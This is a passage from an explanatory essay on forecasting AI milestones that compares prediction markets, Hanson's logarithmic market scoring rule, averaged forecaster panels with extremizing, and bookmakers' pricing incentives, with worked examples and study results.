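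Wolfers and Zitzewitz reply that Manski's model is a worst case, because few people would bet everything they have over a one-point disagreement. In their simulations with risk-averse traders whose beliefs span ten points, the price usually stays within about a point of the mean belief. They also checked this against real beliefs. On the eve of the 2004 US election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls found that 62% of people thought Bush was more likely to win. Those two figures imply a mean belief between 54% and 59%, depending on the assumptions about betting and the spread of beliefs.

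Better data came from a free contest in which an average of 1,320 players gave probabilities for each American football game. The contest scored them with a quadratic rule equivalent to the Brier score. Market prices for the same games were close to the players' mean and median beliefs. The prices were also good forecasts. In 2003, two mock entries that copied prices, one from a real-money exchange and one from a play-money exchange, finished seventh and ninth among almost 2,000 entrants.

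This reply works less well for some of the AI questions people care about most. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that prices become less reliable near zero and one, when beliefs are widely dispersed, and when something limits trading. Their data include a survey of consumers on whether shares would rise by at least 10% in a year, in which beliefs had a standard deviation of 25 points. With so much disagreement, the simulated price depended significantly on how risk-averse Wolfers and Zitzewitz assumed traders to be. Questions about AI catastrophe plausibly have all three problems, and it is also unclear how a bet on catastrophe would pay out.

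### A market for a handful of traders

An exchange needs someone on the other side of every bet, but a specialized question about AI might interest only a dozen people. The economist Robin Hanson designed the logarithmic market scoring rule for this situation. A sponsor funds a program that will take the other side of any bet at a price set by a formula, so the sponsor doesn't need an opinion about the question.

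Researchers have used Hanson's rule to forecast which published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. *Predicting replicability* describes four such projects. Fellow researchers received tokens and traded for ten days or two weeks against a program that followed the rule. They later exchanged their winnings for money.

Let *Y* and *N* be the numbers of yes and no shares that the program has sold. A share pays 1 if it turns out right and nothing otherwise. The cost function is

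*C*(*Y*, *N*) = *b* ln(*e*^(*Y*/*b*) + *e*^(*N*/*b*)),

and a trader pays the amount by which their purchase raises *C*. The current price of a yes share is

*p* = *e*^(*Y*/*b*) / (*e*^(*Y*/*b*) + *e*^(*N*/*b*)).

The sponsor chooses *b*, which determines how much trading it takes to move the price.

Suppose *b* is 100 and nobody has traded yet. The price is 50%, and *C* is 100 ln 2, or 69.3. A trader who believes the probability is 80% buys yes shares until the price reaches 80%. This happens when *e*^(*Y*/100) equals 4, so the trader buys 100 ln 4, or 138.6, shares. *C* rises to 100 ln 5, or 160.9, and the trader pays the difference of 91.6, about 66 cents a share. If the event happens, the shares pay 138.6, a profit of 47.0. Otherwise the trader loses the 91.6.

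These two results are 100 ln(0.8/0.5) and 100 ln(0.2/0.5). In other words, the trader receives *b* times the improvement in the logarithmic score over the previous price, or pays for the deterioration. Because the logarithmic score is proper, a trader who makes one trade and cares only about expected profit does best by moving the price exactly to their own belief:

| Price after the trade | Expected profit for a trader who believes 80% |
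| --- | --- |
| 70% | 16.7 |
| 80% | 19.3 |
| 90% | 14.8 |

A second trader can then move the price from 80% to 95% and earn a reward only for that further improvement. In total, the sponsor pays for the improvement from the opening price to the final one, and never pays twice for the same information. It loses the most, 69.3, if traders push the price almost to certainty and are right. It can't lose more, because *C* is always at least as large as the payout on the winning shares, and the sponsor has collected all of *C* except the initial 69.3.

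The sponsor's choices of *b* and the opening price both matter a great deal. With *b* at 10, the sponsor can lose only 6.9, but one careless trader can spoil the forecast by spending 9.2 to move the price from 50% to 80%. Opening at 50% wastes money if the event is very unlikely. With *b* at 100, the first trader to move the price to 1% makes 68.3 if the event doesn't happen, even though everyone already knew it was unlikely. Opening at 1% avoids this, but the sponsor could lose as much as 460.5 if the event does happen.

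### A million resolved questions

None of this shows that the prices are accurate. In October 2026, Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues at Tel Aviv University published a test of 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus in the journal PNAS, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). The data span ten years and twelve fields, including elections, geopolitics, technology and security, and the questions ran from a few hours to several years.

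The forecasts were very well calibrated overall, according to the abstract that Tabarrok (2026) quotes with approval in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*. This held on all four platforms and in many of the fields. An earlier version of the paper, *The knowability of the future*, emphasizes that forecasts were calibrated even while information was scarce, and NEWSru.co.il reports that this was already true a quarter of the way through a contract's life. Accuracy kept improving after that, mainly because participants got better at telling which events would happen and which wouldn't.

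Probabilities were too high for events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for those involving elections, all areas that matter for policy. Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out in an overall average, so the million-question result makes the forecasts look slightly better than they are in any one field.

The study doesn't establish that prices on AI milestones are also too high, because technology is a much broader category than AI, and Cotra's forecast of METR's time horizon was too low. The study also covers horizons of at most several years. A quarter of the way through a one-month contract, only about three weeks remain, and good calibration at that point is weak evidence that a price for 2040 is well calibrated.

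The study is also weaker evidence for betting than it first appears, because Metaculus is a scored panel rather than a market and Manifold uses play money. If the forecasts were calibrated on all four platforms, calibration doesn't require real money. All four let many people update a public forecast and give them some reward for being right.

Calibration is a modest standard, as the three-question example showed. Decker (2026) makes this objection to the study in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* and compares Brier scores instead. Decker found that the markets consistently beat the standard forecasts available in each area, except for sports betting odds, which come from other betting markets. On geopolitics, they also beat a Uppsala University forecast of combat deaths. This supports the markets more strongly than calibration alone, although Decker admits that nobody knows which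 forecasts people would have relied on if the markets didn't exist.

Individual failures get more attention than averages. *פעמיים בשלושה ימים* (פדובה, 2026) recounts two failures on Polymarket in October 2026. Traders gave Bolsonaro a high chance of winning Brazil's election, and Lula won. Three days later, they favoured Eisenkot throughout Israel's election day, until partial results put Netanyahu ahead. If both favourites had been priced at 70%, there would have been a 9% chance of both losing even if the prices were perfect. A pair of misses like that is not unusual in a year with dozens of elections.

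### Who makes the price accurate?

Theis Ingerslev Jensen of Yale and colleagues studied 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and concluded that about 3% of traders produce the market's accuracy, according to Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026). This suggests a different explanation from the popular "wisdom of crowds", in which the errors of many ordinary people cancel out. The majority of traders pay for the accuracy through their losses. Consistent with this, CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* says that more than half of accounts lost money on the November 2026 elections.

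Asking only the 3% would require knowing who they are. A reader who picks a single modeler, or an institute that recruits a panel, has to judge in advance who forecasts well. In a market, people select themselves by risking their own money, and those who misjudge their ability lose influence as they lose money. The $900 sceptic and the $100 optimist are a small example of this process. The theory of wealth-weighted prices would predict a small informed minority, at least after enough questions have resolved.

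The finding does undermine some common reasons for trusting a price. Having many traders doesn't guarantee quality if nearly all of them don't affect the result, and a market doesn't necessarily combine many independent views. If the few traders who set the price of an AI contract all extrapolate METR's time horizon, the price will have the same weaknesses as a single modeler's forecast, and the reasons will be harder to see because traders don't have to publish their reasoning.

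Informed traders also need people to win money from. Sports and elections attract many people who bet for fun or out of loyalty. A technical question about AI research may attract only people who know the subject well, and they have little reason to bet against each other once each suspects that the others know more. A sponsor using Hanson's rule can solve this problem by knowingly taking the losing side of their bets.

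### Is there enough money in AI questions?

Betting has grown enormously, but most of the money is bet on subjects other than AI risk. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that sports make up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's. It also reports a $686,000 market on how often Elon Musk would tweet in a week. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* mentions $400 million in bets on Donald Trump's inauguration and $327 million on a disputed election in Romania.

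The exchange Intrade once offered contracts on the global temperature for 2012, with a separate contract for each interval of 0.05°C. Few people were interested in the subject, and those who were had to spread their bets over many contracts. *Joint-outcome prediction markets for climate risks* explains that some of the contracts traded so little that it was hard to infer reliable probabilities from their prices. A market on the arrival of AGI, with a contract for each year, could easily have the same problem.

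Decker found no general tendency for larger markets to be more accurate, but the questions that attract the most money may also be harder. To account for this, Decker looked at money that arrived by chance. When people win a bet on Polymarket, they spend much of the winnings on the kinds of market they already used. Suppose one trader bets on the presidential election and on New York's weather, and another takes the opposite side of the election and bets on basketball. The election result then determines whether weather or basketball markets receive extra money, for reasons unrelated to either. Decker found that such windfalls changed neither prices nor accuracy in the short run.

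This suggests that active traders had already bet enough for prices to reflect what they knew. It doesn't show what would happen in a market with almost no traders, and Decker thinks the prospect of a larger market could still lead people to invest in better forecasts. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) reports that Hypermind, a smaller forecasting market, had an average calibration error below one percentage point across 1,141 markets over twelve years. Those markets drew about a million trades, an average of fewer than 900 each. This is the company's own assessment, but it suggests that a market can work without hundreds of millions of dollars.

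Bettors can also put money into a market quickly when its subject gets into the news. After an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket's price for the World Health Organization declaring a pandemic that year reached 19%, then fell to 5% as the initial shock wore off, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*. The fall doesn't prove that 19% was a mistake. But a forecast is most useful before everyone is worried, when a market on an unfamiliar AI risk would have the fewest traders.

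The case for competing bettors depends on whether research on the question would pay. Suppose a contract on an AI milestone costs 20 cents, and a week of study convinces a researcher that the probability is 30%. If $1,000 worth of contracts is on offer at that price, the researcher can buy 5,000 contracts and expect a profit of $500, which is poor pay for a week of expert work. With $20,000 worth on offer, the expected profit would be $10,000.

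A sponsor could create the same $500 incentive with Hanson's rule by setting *b* to about 17,750. If 30% is the true probability and nobody trades further, the sponsor's expected loss is also $500, much less than the thousands of dollars Alexander quotes for a team of superforecasters. In the worst case, later traders push the price to near certainty, the milestone happens, and the sponsor loses about $28,600. The sponsor has to keep that much in reserve until the question resolves.

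## The case for combining many forecasts without betting

A sponsor who can't tie up $28,600 could instead ask a few dozen researchers for their probabilities and average the answers. The third view is that a crowd is accurate mainly because someone combines many judgments, and that trading is only one way to combine them. In Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, the market price is also an average of traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

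### What averaging gains

Suppose three forecasters give an AI milestone probabilities of 10%, 30% and 80%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.81, 0.49 and 0.04, which average 0.447. Their mean forecast is 40%, and its squared error is 0.36. The difference of 0.087 equals the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean.

This works for any set of forecasts. Split each forecaster's error into the distance from the forecast *p*ᵢ to the mean *p̄* and the distance from the mean to the outcome *o*:

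*p*ᵢ − *o* = (*p*ᵢ − *p̄*) + (*p̄* − *o*).

Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross term, 2(*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)(*p̄* − *o*). Over the whole group the cross terms sum to zero, because distances from a mean always cancel. Averaging what is left and rearranging gives

(*p̄* − *o*)² = average of (*p*ᵢ − *o*)² − average of (*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)².

If the milestone hadn't happened, the three forecasts' squared errors would have averaged 0.247 and the mean forecast's would have been 0.16, again 0.087 lower. So a reader who can't tell which of the three is best should expect a better Brier score from the mean than from picking one at random. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out that the mean's logarithmic score is also never worse than the average of the individual forecasts' scores.

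But the group can easily do worse than its best member. The forecaster who said 80% scored 0.04, compared with the group's 0.36. Disagreement also isn't valuable in itself. Adding a fourth person who says 0% raises the spread to 0.095, but it raises the average squared error to 0.585, so the group's score worsens to 0.49.

### How many forecasters is a crowd worth?

Larger groups help only to the extent that their members make different mistakes. Suppose each forecaster's error has variance *s*², and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation *r*. The sum of *n* errors then contains *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average error:

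*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

Adding forecasters shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. The table gives the result as the number of fully independent forecasters who would do equally well.

| Correlation | 5 forecasters | 100 forecasters | No limit on forecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

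If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of a hundred forecasts is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. If each forecaster's date for a milestone is typically off by five years, the average of the hundred will typically be off by about three and a half years, compared with six months if their errors were independent.

AI forecasters' errors are probably quite correlated, because so many of them start from METR's time horizon. If so, adding one person with a different method can improve the combined forecast more than adding another hundred with the same one. Suppose each forecast has error variance *s*² and the errors of any two group members have a correlation of 0.5. Doubling the group from 100 to 200 lowers the variance of the average only from 0.505*s*² to 0.5025*s*². Adding one independent outsider to the original 100, no better than any single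 member, lowers it to 0.34*s*², but only if the outsider gets about a third of the total weight. An equal-weight average would give the outsider 1/101 of the weight and lose nearly all of that improvement.

### Mean, median or log-odds?

The mean isn't the only way to combine forecasts. FRI reports medians. Another rule converts each probability to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), averages those, and converts the result back. The rules differ most when somebody gives an extreme answer. Suppose four forecasters say 5%, 8%, 10% and 12%:

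| Fifth forecast | Mean | Median | Log-odds average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 25.0% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.1% | 7.0% | 8% | 3.6% |
| 0.001% | 7.0% | 8% | 1.5% |

A high outlier moves the mean more than it moves the median or the log-odds average. If the fifth forecaster answers one in a hundred thousand instead of one in a thousand, the mean barely changes, but the log-odds average falls by more than half. That is desirable if the fifth forecaster knows something and terrible if they were careless. An answer of exactly 0% would make the log-odds average zero whatever the others said. The median ignores how extreme the fifth forecast is, so it protects against cranks but also discards what a real insider knows.

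*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared the mean and median of the first thirty forecasts for each question in tournament data, and the median generally did better. The choice often matters little, though. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) combined ten forecasts from a language model and got Brier scores of 0.1140 with the mean and 0.1138 with the median. Giving recent forecasts more weight can matter more. On 847 resolved Metaculus questions, the equally weighted mean, median and log-odds average scored between 0.130 and 0.138, but favoring recent forecasts improved the median's score from 0.134 to 0.121.

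### When to push the average further

All three rules can be too cautious, as a coin example in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates. The coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and two experts forecast the next flip. Each has privately seen a different earlier flip, and both flips were heads. After seeing one head, each expert correctly forecasts 2/3, so any average of their forecasts is also 2/3. But someone who had seen both flips would forecast 3/4, as *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) calculates. If the experts had seen the same flip, 2/3 would have been correct.

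Averaging forecasts doesn't add up the separate pieces of evidence behind them, as a combined forecast should. The usual remedy is extremizing, which multiplies the average log-odds by a factor above 1 and so pushes the forecast away from 50%. The coin example needs a factor of 1.58, which turns odds of 2 to 1 into 3 to 1, or 75%. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a US intelligence forecasting tournament, used a factor of 2 in one of its studies. That factor would make the coin forecast too high, at 80%.

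The right extremizing factor depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, which can't be determined from the forecasts alone. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that, under its assumptions, a small amount of extremizing is more likely to help than to hurt. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) finds that shared information reduces the right amount of extremizing, and can even mean that the combined forecast should be less extreme than the average. This may well apply to a hundred people who have all read the same METR report.

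The correct multiplier also depends on overconfidence. If two forecasters with separate evidence both exaggerate their log-odds by a factor *k*, their average log-odds should be multiplied by 2/*k*, according to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026). When *k* is above 2, the average should therefore be moved toward 50%. On the Metaculus questions, extremizing the equal-weight log-odds average by a factor of 2.5 worsened its logarithmic penalty from 0.409 to 0.430.

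For unlikely events, the standard formula, which extremizes away from 50%, can move the forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose it rains on 20% of days and forecasters give an average of 30% for tomorrow. Their evidence points towards rain, so combining it should raise the forecast above 30%, as *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) explains. Doubling the distance from 50%, measured in log-odds, instead lowers the forecast to 16%, which is below the base rate. Doubling the distance from the base rate gives 42%. The standard formula would likewise turn an average forecast of 10% for an AI disaster into 1.2%. If the forecasters had started from a base rate of 2% and found reasons for more concern, the result would be lower than where they started. Extremizing from the base rate would avoid this, but nobody knows the base rate for AI catastrophe.

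### Who should count for more?

A panel can give more weight to members with better track records, much as a market gives more influence to traders who have won more money to bet with. Pavel Atanasov, who worked on the Good Judgment Project, writes in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that about twenty questions per forecaster were enough to make this weighting useful. Accurate forecasters also tended to update often and in small steps, so a panel can give more weight to members who do this before any question resolves. Those who considered themselves experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate. This is a problem for markets because traders have to judge for themselves when they know enough to bet heavily, and Atanasov found that they often judge badly.

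Short track records mostly reflect luck. If a hundred equally skilled forecasters each have a 70% chance of leaning the right way on any question, about 17 of them will get the first five all right. A formula that gives much more weight to forecasters with better records would then rely on those 17 and discard most of the crowd. It may also increase the correlation between the forecasters' errors, if the leaders did well because they all used the same method. AI benchmark questions can supply twenty results fairly quickly, but it is unclear how well skill at forecasting benchmarks predicts skill at forecasting disasters.

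### Panels against markets

The Good Judgment Project compared panels with markets directly. Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to one or the other to forecast 261 geopolitical events. Traders used an exchange with an order book, while panel members gave probabilities, alone or in teams. The project ranked traders by earnings and panel members by Brier score. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the teams had up to 15 members, each of the two seasons lasted ten months, and the project excluded superforecasters from the comparison.

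The market beat the simple mean of the panel's forecasts in both seasons. The teams beat the market once the project favoured recent forecasts, weighted members by past accuracy and recalibrated the result. Atanasov puts the reduction in error at 10–20%. The teams' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions, which is encouraging for AI forecasting because many of its important questions won't be answered for years.

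The winning panels had teammates to talk to and the traders didn't, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of trading. The project's next test came closer. In the tournament's third year, it randomly assigned 535 volunteers to a market and made them state a probability before every order. The same people, looking at the same information, therefore produced both a price and a set of stated beliefs on 113 questions, which stayed open for an average of 102 days. The project had fixed its formula for combining the beliefs using earlier data. This version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 2, so answering 50% throughout scores 0.5:

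| Forecast | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Simple mean of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Newest 20% of beliefs only | 0.249 |
| The same, weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| The same, extremized | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |

Most of the improvement came from dropping old forecasts and weighting the rest, and little came from extremizing. The final lead over the market was small and could be due to chance (*p* = 0.15). But averaging the price with the combined beliefs beat the price alone on 85% of the questions, a statistically significant improvement. The traders evidently knew things that the price didn't reflect. Beliefs did better than prices when a question was months from resolution or the gap between buying and selling prices was wide, but worse just before the question resolved.

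However, the traders could see the market price when they stated their beliefs, so the test doesn't show that a panel would do as well without a market. No one in either experiment traded for real money, and Atanasov concedes that thousands of traders with large sums at stake might have done better.

*How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?*, by Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi, describes three real-money markets run in 2023 and 2024 using Hanson's rule, each with about 300 traders who received €10 to start with. On about 25 events that panels on Good Judgment Open or Metaculus had also forecast, the markets' Brier score was 0.046 and the panels' was 0.073 (lower is better). The wording and deadlines of the questions didn't always match. A bigger problem is that almost nine-tenths of the difference in scores comes from six forecasts about a single presidential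 election in Argentina, where the markets gave Javier Milei a better chance than the panels did. Without those six, the markets score 0.018 and the panels 0.022.

Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* found that a panel of professional superforecasters outperformed Polymarket, a large real-money exchange, on 25 interest-rate meetings of four central banks. The panel scored 0.102 and Polymarket 0.126 (lower is better), and the panel was ahead on 76% of days. The sample is small, and Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which sells the panel's forecasts. The panelists were also selected for accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about panels of ordinary experts.

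### What a panel lacks

Defenders of markets reply that someone has to recruit and pay a panel. The 535 volunteers could each earn a $250 gift card, for a total of at most about $134,000, or less than $1,200 a question. But those volunteers were traders, and their market cost just as much. Only a public exchange with enough losing bettors avoids this expense, and its markets with little trading may be less accurate. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that Kalshi's markets on individual congressional districts, which ran for six days and attracted little money, were less accurate than its markets on bigger races.

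Panels are also slow, since a forecast doesn't change until its author revises it. Favouring recent forecasts helps only if some members have updated theirs. Even fresh forecasts may be less accurate than a market. In Crosier's weather data, Kalshi's error was still 11% lower than the official forecast's when the last official update came out on the morning in question. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) offers a theoretical reason. In its model, a poll collects everyone's view once, while a market lets people respond to each other over several rounds, so the market is always more accurate. This seems to be an argument for several rounds rather than for betting, since a panel can also have several rounds if its members discuss a question and revise their answers.

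Panels can't easily answer the objection that outsiders have no way to correct them, whereas a critic can correct a market price by betting. Someone sure that FRI's median is wrong can't change it unless invited to join the panel. Even on an open platform, a newcomer's forecast may get very little weight because they have no track record.

*Prediction Without Markets* adds that if a panel regularly beat the market, a trader could copy its forecasts and make money until the price caught up, so no public forecast should stay ahead for long. In practice, the price can be slow to catch up. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* calculates that a Kalshi trader who trusted FiveThirtyEight's poll-based forecast of which party would control the House would have earned 32 cents per dollar staked. That was one contest, and markets beat every poll-based model in the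 presidential race. If Karvetski's result is more than luck, anyone who buys Good Judgment's interest-rate forecasts can profit from them on Polymarket, and the panel's lead should shrink as they do.

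## Why a dealer's quote can differ from its belief

A panel member whose forecasts are graded by Brier score does best by stating exactly what they believe. A bookmaker profits from the bets its odds attract, so its most profitable odds can imply a probability it doesn't believe. Anyone who reads a dealer's price as a forecast needs to know how large the difference can be and in which direction.

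### Inventory

Suppose a dealer sells contracts that pay £1 if a laboratory announces some AI milestone this year. The dealer believes the probability is 20%, but customers have already bought 1,000 contracts, so it will owe them £1,000 if the milestone is announced. If the dealer dislikes risk, it will want more than 20p for the next contract, because selling it would add to that possible loss.

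The usual way to calculate the extra amount is to value a position at its expected profit minus half the dealer's risk aversion, γ, times the variance of the profit. A £1 contract on an event with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.16 here. A position of *Q* such contracts has variance *Q*²*p*(1 − *p*), and one more contract adds about 2*Qp*(1 − *p*). The price at which the dealer is indifferent to selling another contract is therefore

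*p* + γ*Qp*(1 − *p*).

If γ is 0.0002, the dealer would pay £100 to avoid a coin flip for £1,000. Its price is then 0.20 + 0.0002 × 1,000 × 0.16, or about 23%. A dealer with the same belief and the opposite position would quote about 17%. Hanson's trading program is only a formula, but it moves its price in almost the same way. With *b* at 5,000 and an opening price of 20%, its price rises to 23.4% after it sells 1,000 yes shares.

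A reader who knew the dealer's position and risk aversion could subtract the three points, but dealers publish neither. But the adjustment may be small in practice. In *Illegal Sports Bookmakers*, Strumpf (2003) studied records that authorities had seized from six bookmakers in and around New York. One large operation took about half a million dollars in bets a day and often won or lost $100,000 in a day. It could have hedged fairly cheaply but chose not to, so its γ was probably close to zero. Smaller bookmakers hedged part of their risk. Strumpf acknowledges that bookmakers who get arrested may be unusually fond of risk.

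*Optimal Mark-up and Arbitrages in the Betting Market* (2012) gives inventory a larger role in setting odds. It argues that risk-averse bookmakers should keep adjusting their odds to make their profits less volatile, which sometimes lets a customer lock in a profit by betting on every outcome at different bookmakers. These opportunities arose daily among online bookmakers, with an average gross return of 1.14%. But they would also arise if some bookmakers reacted to news faster than others, so they are only weak evidence that inventory affects the odds.

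### Customers who know more

Even a dealer that doesn't mind risk can lose money to customers who know more than it does. In 1985, the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom worked out how this affects prices. Suppose the dealer thinks an event has a 30% chance and one customer in five knows the outcome. The informed customers buy if the event will happen and sell if it won't, while everyone else buys or sells at random.

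If the event is going to happen, the next customer buys with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6. If it isn't, that probability is 0.4. By Bayes' rule, the chance of the event given that the next customer buys is

0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.39.

The same calculation for a customer who sells gives 0.22, so the dealer sells at 39p and buys at 22p. It breaks even at those prices. Of every 100 customers, on average 6 informed and 40 uninformed ones buy. The dealer loses about 61p to each informed buyer and makes about 9p from each uninformed one, so the total gains offset the total losses.

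A reader who saw only the 39p selling price would overestimate the dealer's belief by nine points. The midpoint of the two prices, 30.7%, is close to that belief. The rescaling method for bookmakers' odds is less accurate. When the dealer buys at 22p, that is equivalent to selling a "no" contract at 78p, so the "yes" and "no" selling prices imply probabilities that sum to 1.17, and dividing 39% by that sum gives 33.5%.

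The dealer also learns from each trade. After one customer purchase, its belief rises to 39%, and it now sells at 49p and buys at 30p. If the event is going to happen, the dealer's belief will typically reach 90% after about 38 trades. Uninformed customers pay for this learning, because the dealer recovers from them the money it loses to informed ones.

### Why might insiders shorten the odds on longshots?

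In the early 1990s, the economist Hyun Song Shin used insiders to explain the favourite-longshot bias, the tendency of odds to overstate unlikely outcomes and understate likely ones. Whelan (2023), in *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?*, sets out Shin's 1992 model. A share *z* of customers know the winner and bet on it. Each of the others is certain that one particular competitor will win, and the share who back a competitor equals its true probability *p*. If everyone bets the same amount, the bookmaker's expected payout on a competitor at odds *D* is

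(*zp* + (1 − *z*)*p*²)*D*

per unit of total betting. Insiders back this competitor only when it is going to win, which happens with probability *p*. A share *p* of the other customers always back it, and they win with probability *p*, which gives the squared term.

Insiders therefore hold a larger share of the winning bets when a longshot wins. If 2% of customers are insiders, they hold 2% of the winning bets when a 90% favourite wins and 17% when a 10% longshot wins. The bookmaker protects itself by offering shorter odds on the longshot. In Shin's model, an outside limit fixes the overround, and the bookmaker sets its quoted probabilities in proportion to the square root of *zp* + (1 − *z*)*p*². The table applies this formula to the 10% longshot, with an overround of 7%.

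| Share of insiders | Odds on the longshot | Rescaled probability | Average loss from backing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.35 | 10.0% | 6.5% |
| 2% | 8.69 | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| 10% | 7.07 | 13.2% | 29.3% |

The bias is well established. Whelan sorted the bets on 84,230 European football matches into ten equal groups by their estimated chance of winning. Bettors lost 17% of the money staked on the group with the lowest chance and 2% on the group with the highest. In professional tennis, the losses were 23% and 3%.

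Whelan doubts that insiders explain it. The ordinary customers in Shin's 1992 model accept any odds at which a winning bet makes money, whereas real customers respond strongly to price. When the UK replaced its tax on bets with a tax on bookmakers' profits in 2001, off-course betting doubled over the following year. Whelan also examines a version of Shin's 1991 model in which customers care about the odds and their beliefs are right on average. Raising the share of insiders from zero to 10% then barely changes the odds on favourites relative to longshots, but it drives the bookmaker out of business. With 5% insiders, the bookmaker can profit only on matches where the favourite has more than an 85% chance of winning, and with somewhat more insiders it can't profit on any match.

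Insiders are probably a bigger problem for questions about AI than for football, because a laboratory's employees know a lot about its release plans. If Whelan's version of the model is right, the main effect may be that no dealer wants to quote a price on a question such as whether a new AI system will come out by March.

### Levitt's bookmakers

Popular accounts say that bookmakers try to attract equal money to both sides, so that the losers pay the winners and the bookmaker keeps a commission. On this view, a bookmaker only has to predict how its customers will bet. Levitt (2002) tested this in *How Do Markets Function?* with data on American football, where most bets involve a point spread. If the spread makes the home team a 3-point favourite, a bet on the home team wins only if the team wins by more than 3 points. Customers risk $110 to win $100 on either side, so a spread that reflects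 the bookmaker's belief should give each side about a 50% chance.

Earlier researchers mostly had data only on prices. Levitt also had data on which side people chose, from a contest at an online bookmaker during the 2001–02 season. The 285 entrants paid $250 each and picked five games a week against the spread, making 19,770 picks on 242 games. The top entrant won $42,750.

In the median game, almost two-thirds of the picks were on one side. Some of this imbalance was predictable, since favourites attracted 60.6% of the picks overall and 68.2% when playing away. A bookmaker who wanted equal money on both sides could have moved the spread against these teams until the picks evened out. But in the five days before a game, bookmakers changed the spread only 1.4 times on average, usually by half a point.

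Levitt's explanation is that the imbalance is profitable. Let *f* be the share of money on the favourite and *p* its chance of beating the spread. The bookmaker's expected profit per dollar of bets, counting each bet as $1 with a 10-cent commission if it loses, is

2.1(*f* + *p* − 2*fp*) − 1.

Profit is 5% if either *f* or *p* is one half. But suppose customers like favourites enough to keep 63% of the money on them even when the spread gives them only a 48% chance. Profit then rises to 6.1%. If the bookmaker moved the spread far enough to split the money evenly, profit would fall back to 5%, so the most profitable spread lies between that one and the one that gives each side an even chance.

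The results of the games fit this explanation. Over 21 seasons and 4,793 games, favourites beat the spread 48.2% of the time, and away favourites only 46.7%. Someone who read the spread as a 50% forecast would have been off by about two percentage points on favourites overall and three on away favourites. These errors are small for someone who wants a forecast, but they matter a great deal to bookmakers. Levitt estimates that exploiting customers' preferences raised bookmakers' gross profit by 23%.

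This strategy exposes the bookmaker to losses on individual games, but gains on other games mostly offset them over a season of about 250. Levitt calculates that a bookmaker in the 63% example would lose money less than once in a hundred seasons. A dealer in AI contracts couldn't count on this, because one breakthrough might make it pay out on many of them at once. If the bookmaker's results on any two games had a correlation of just 0.1, it would lose money in roughly one season in four. The AI dealer would therefore have more reason than a football bookmaker to adjust its prices for inventory.

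### Did the bookmakers know more than the bettors?

The strategy works only if customers can't outguess the bookmaker. Levitt found no sign that any of the 285 bettors could do so consistently. Their final totals looked like the results of coin flips, and those who had done well early in the season did no better than the others later on. In the published version, *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets?*, Levitt (2004) concludes that bookmakers are better than bettors at predicting games.

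The test for skill was not very powerful. Many entrants dropped out, and Levitt filled in their missing picks with simulated coin flips, which makes the final totals look more like luck. Entrants also had no money at stake on individual games. If the bookmakers had known exactly as much as the entrants, the entrants would still have won about half their picks.

Together, the picks may even have contained information that the spread lacked. Given the bias towards favourites, Levitt would have expected 49.45% of the picks to win, but 50.1% did. Picks that were popular compared with others of the same type did somewhat better than unpopular ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

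Even if Levitt is right about the bookmakers' skill, the best-informed party in this market was publishing prices it knew to be slightly wrong. This complicates the comparison between a single modeler and a crowd, because a quote's accuracy depends on the dealer's incentives as well as its knowledge.

### Popular teams and sure profits

Bookmakers can also exploit team loyalty. The New York bookmakers in Strumpf's records mostly followed the odds in Nevada's legal market, but gave worse odds on the local teams. The larger ones also tracked each customer's past bets. Loyal Yankees supporters were willing to pay an extra 4.2 cents per dollar bet. For a team with an even chance of winning, that is like quoting 52% instead of 50%. Charging more worked only on customers who reliably bet on the same side, since anyone else could have taken the other side at better odds. These customers were a small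 part of the business, so the effect on profits was modest.

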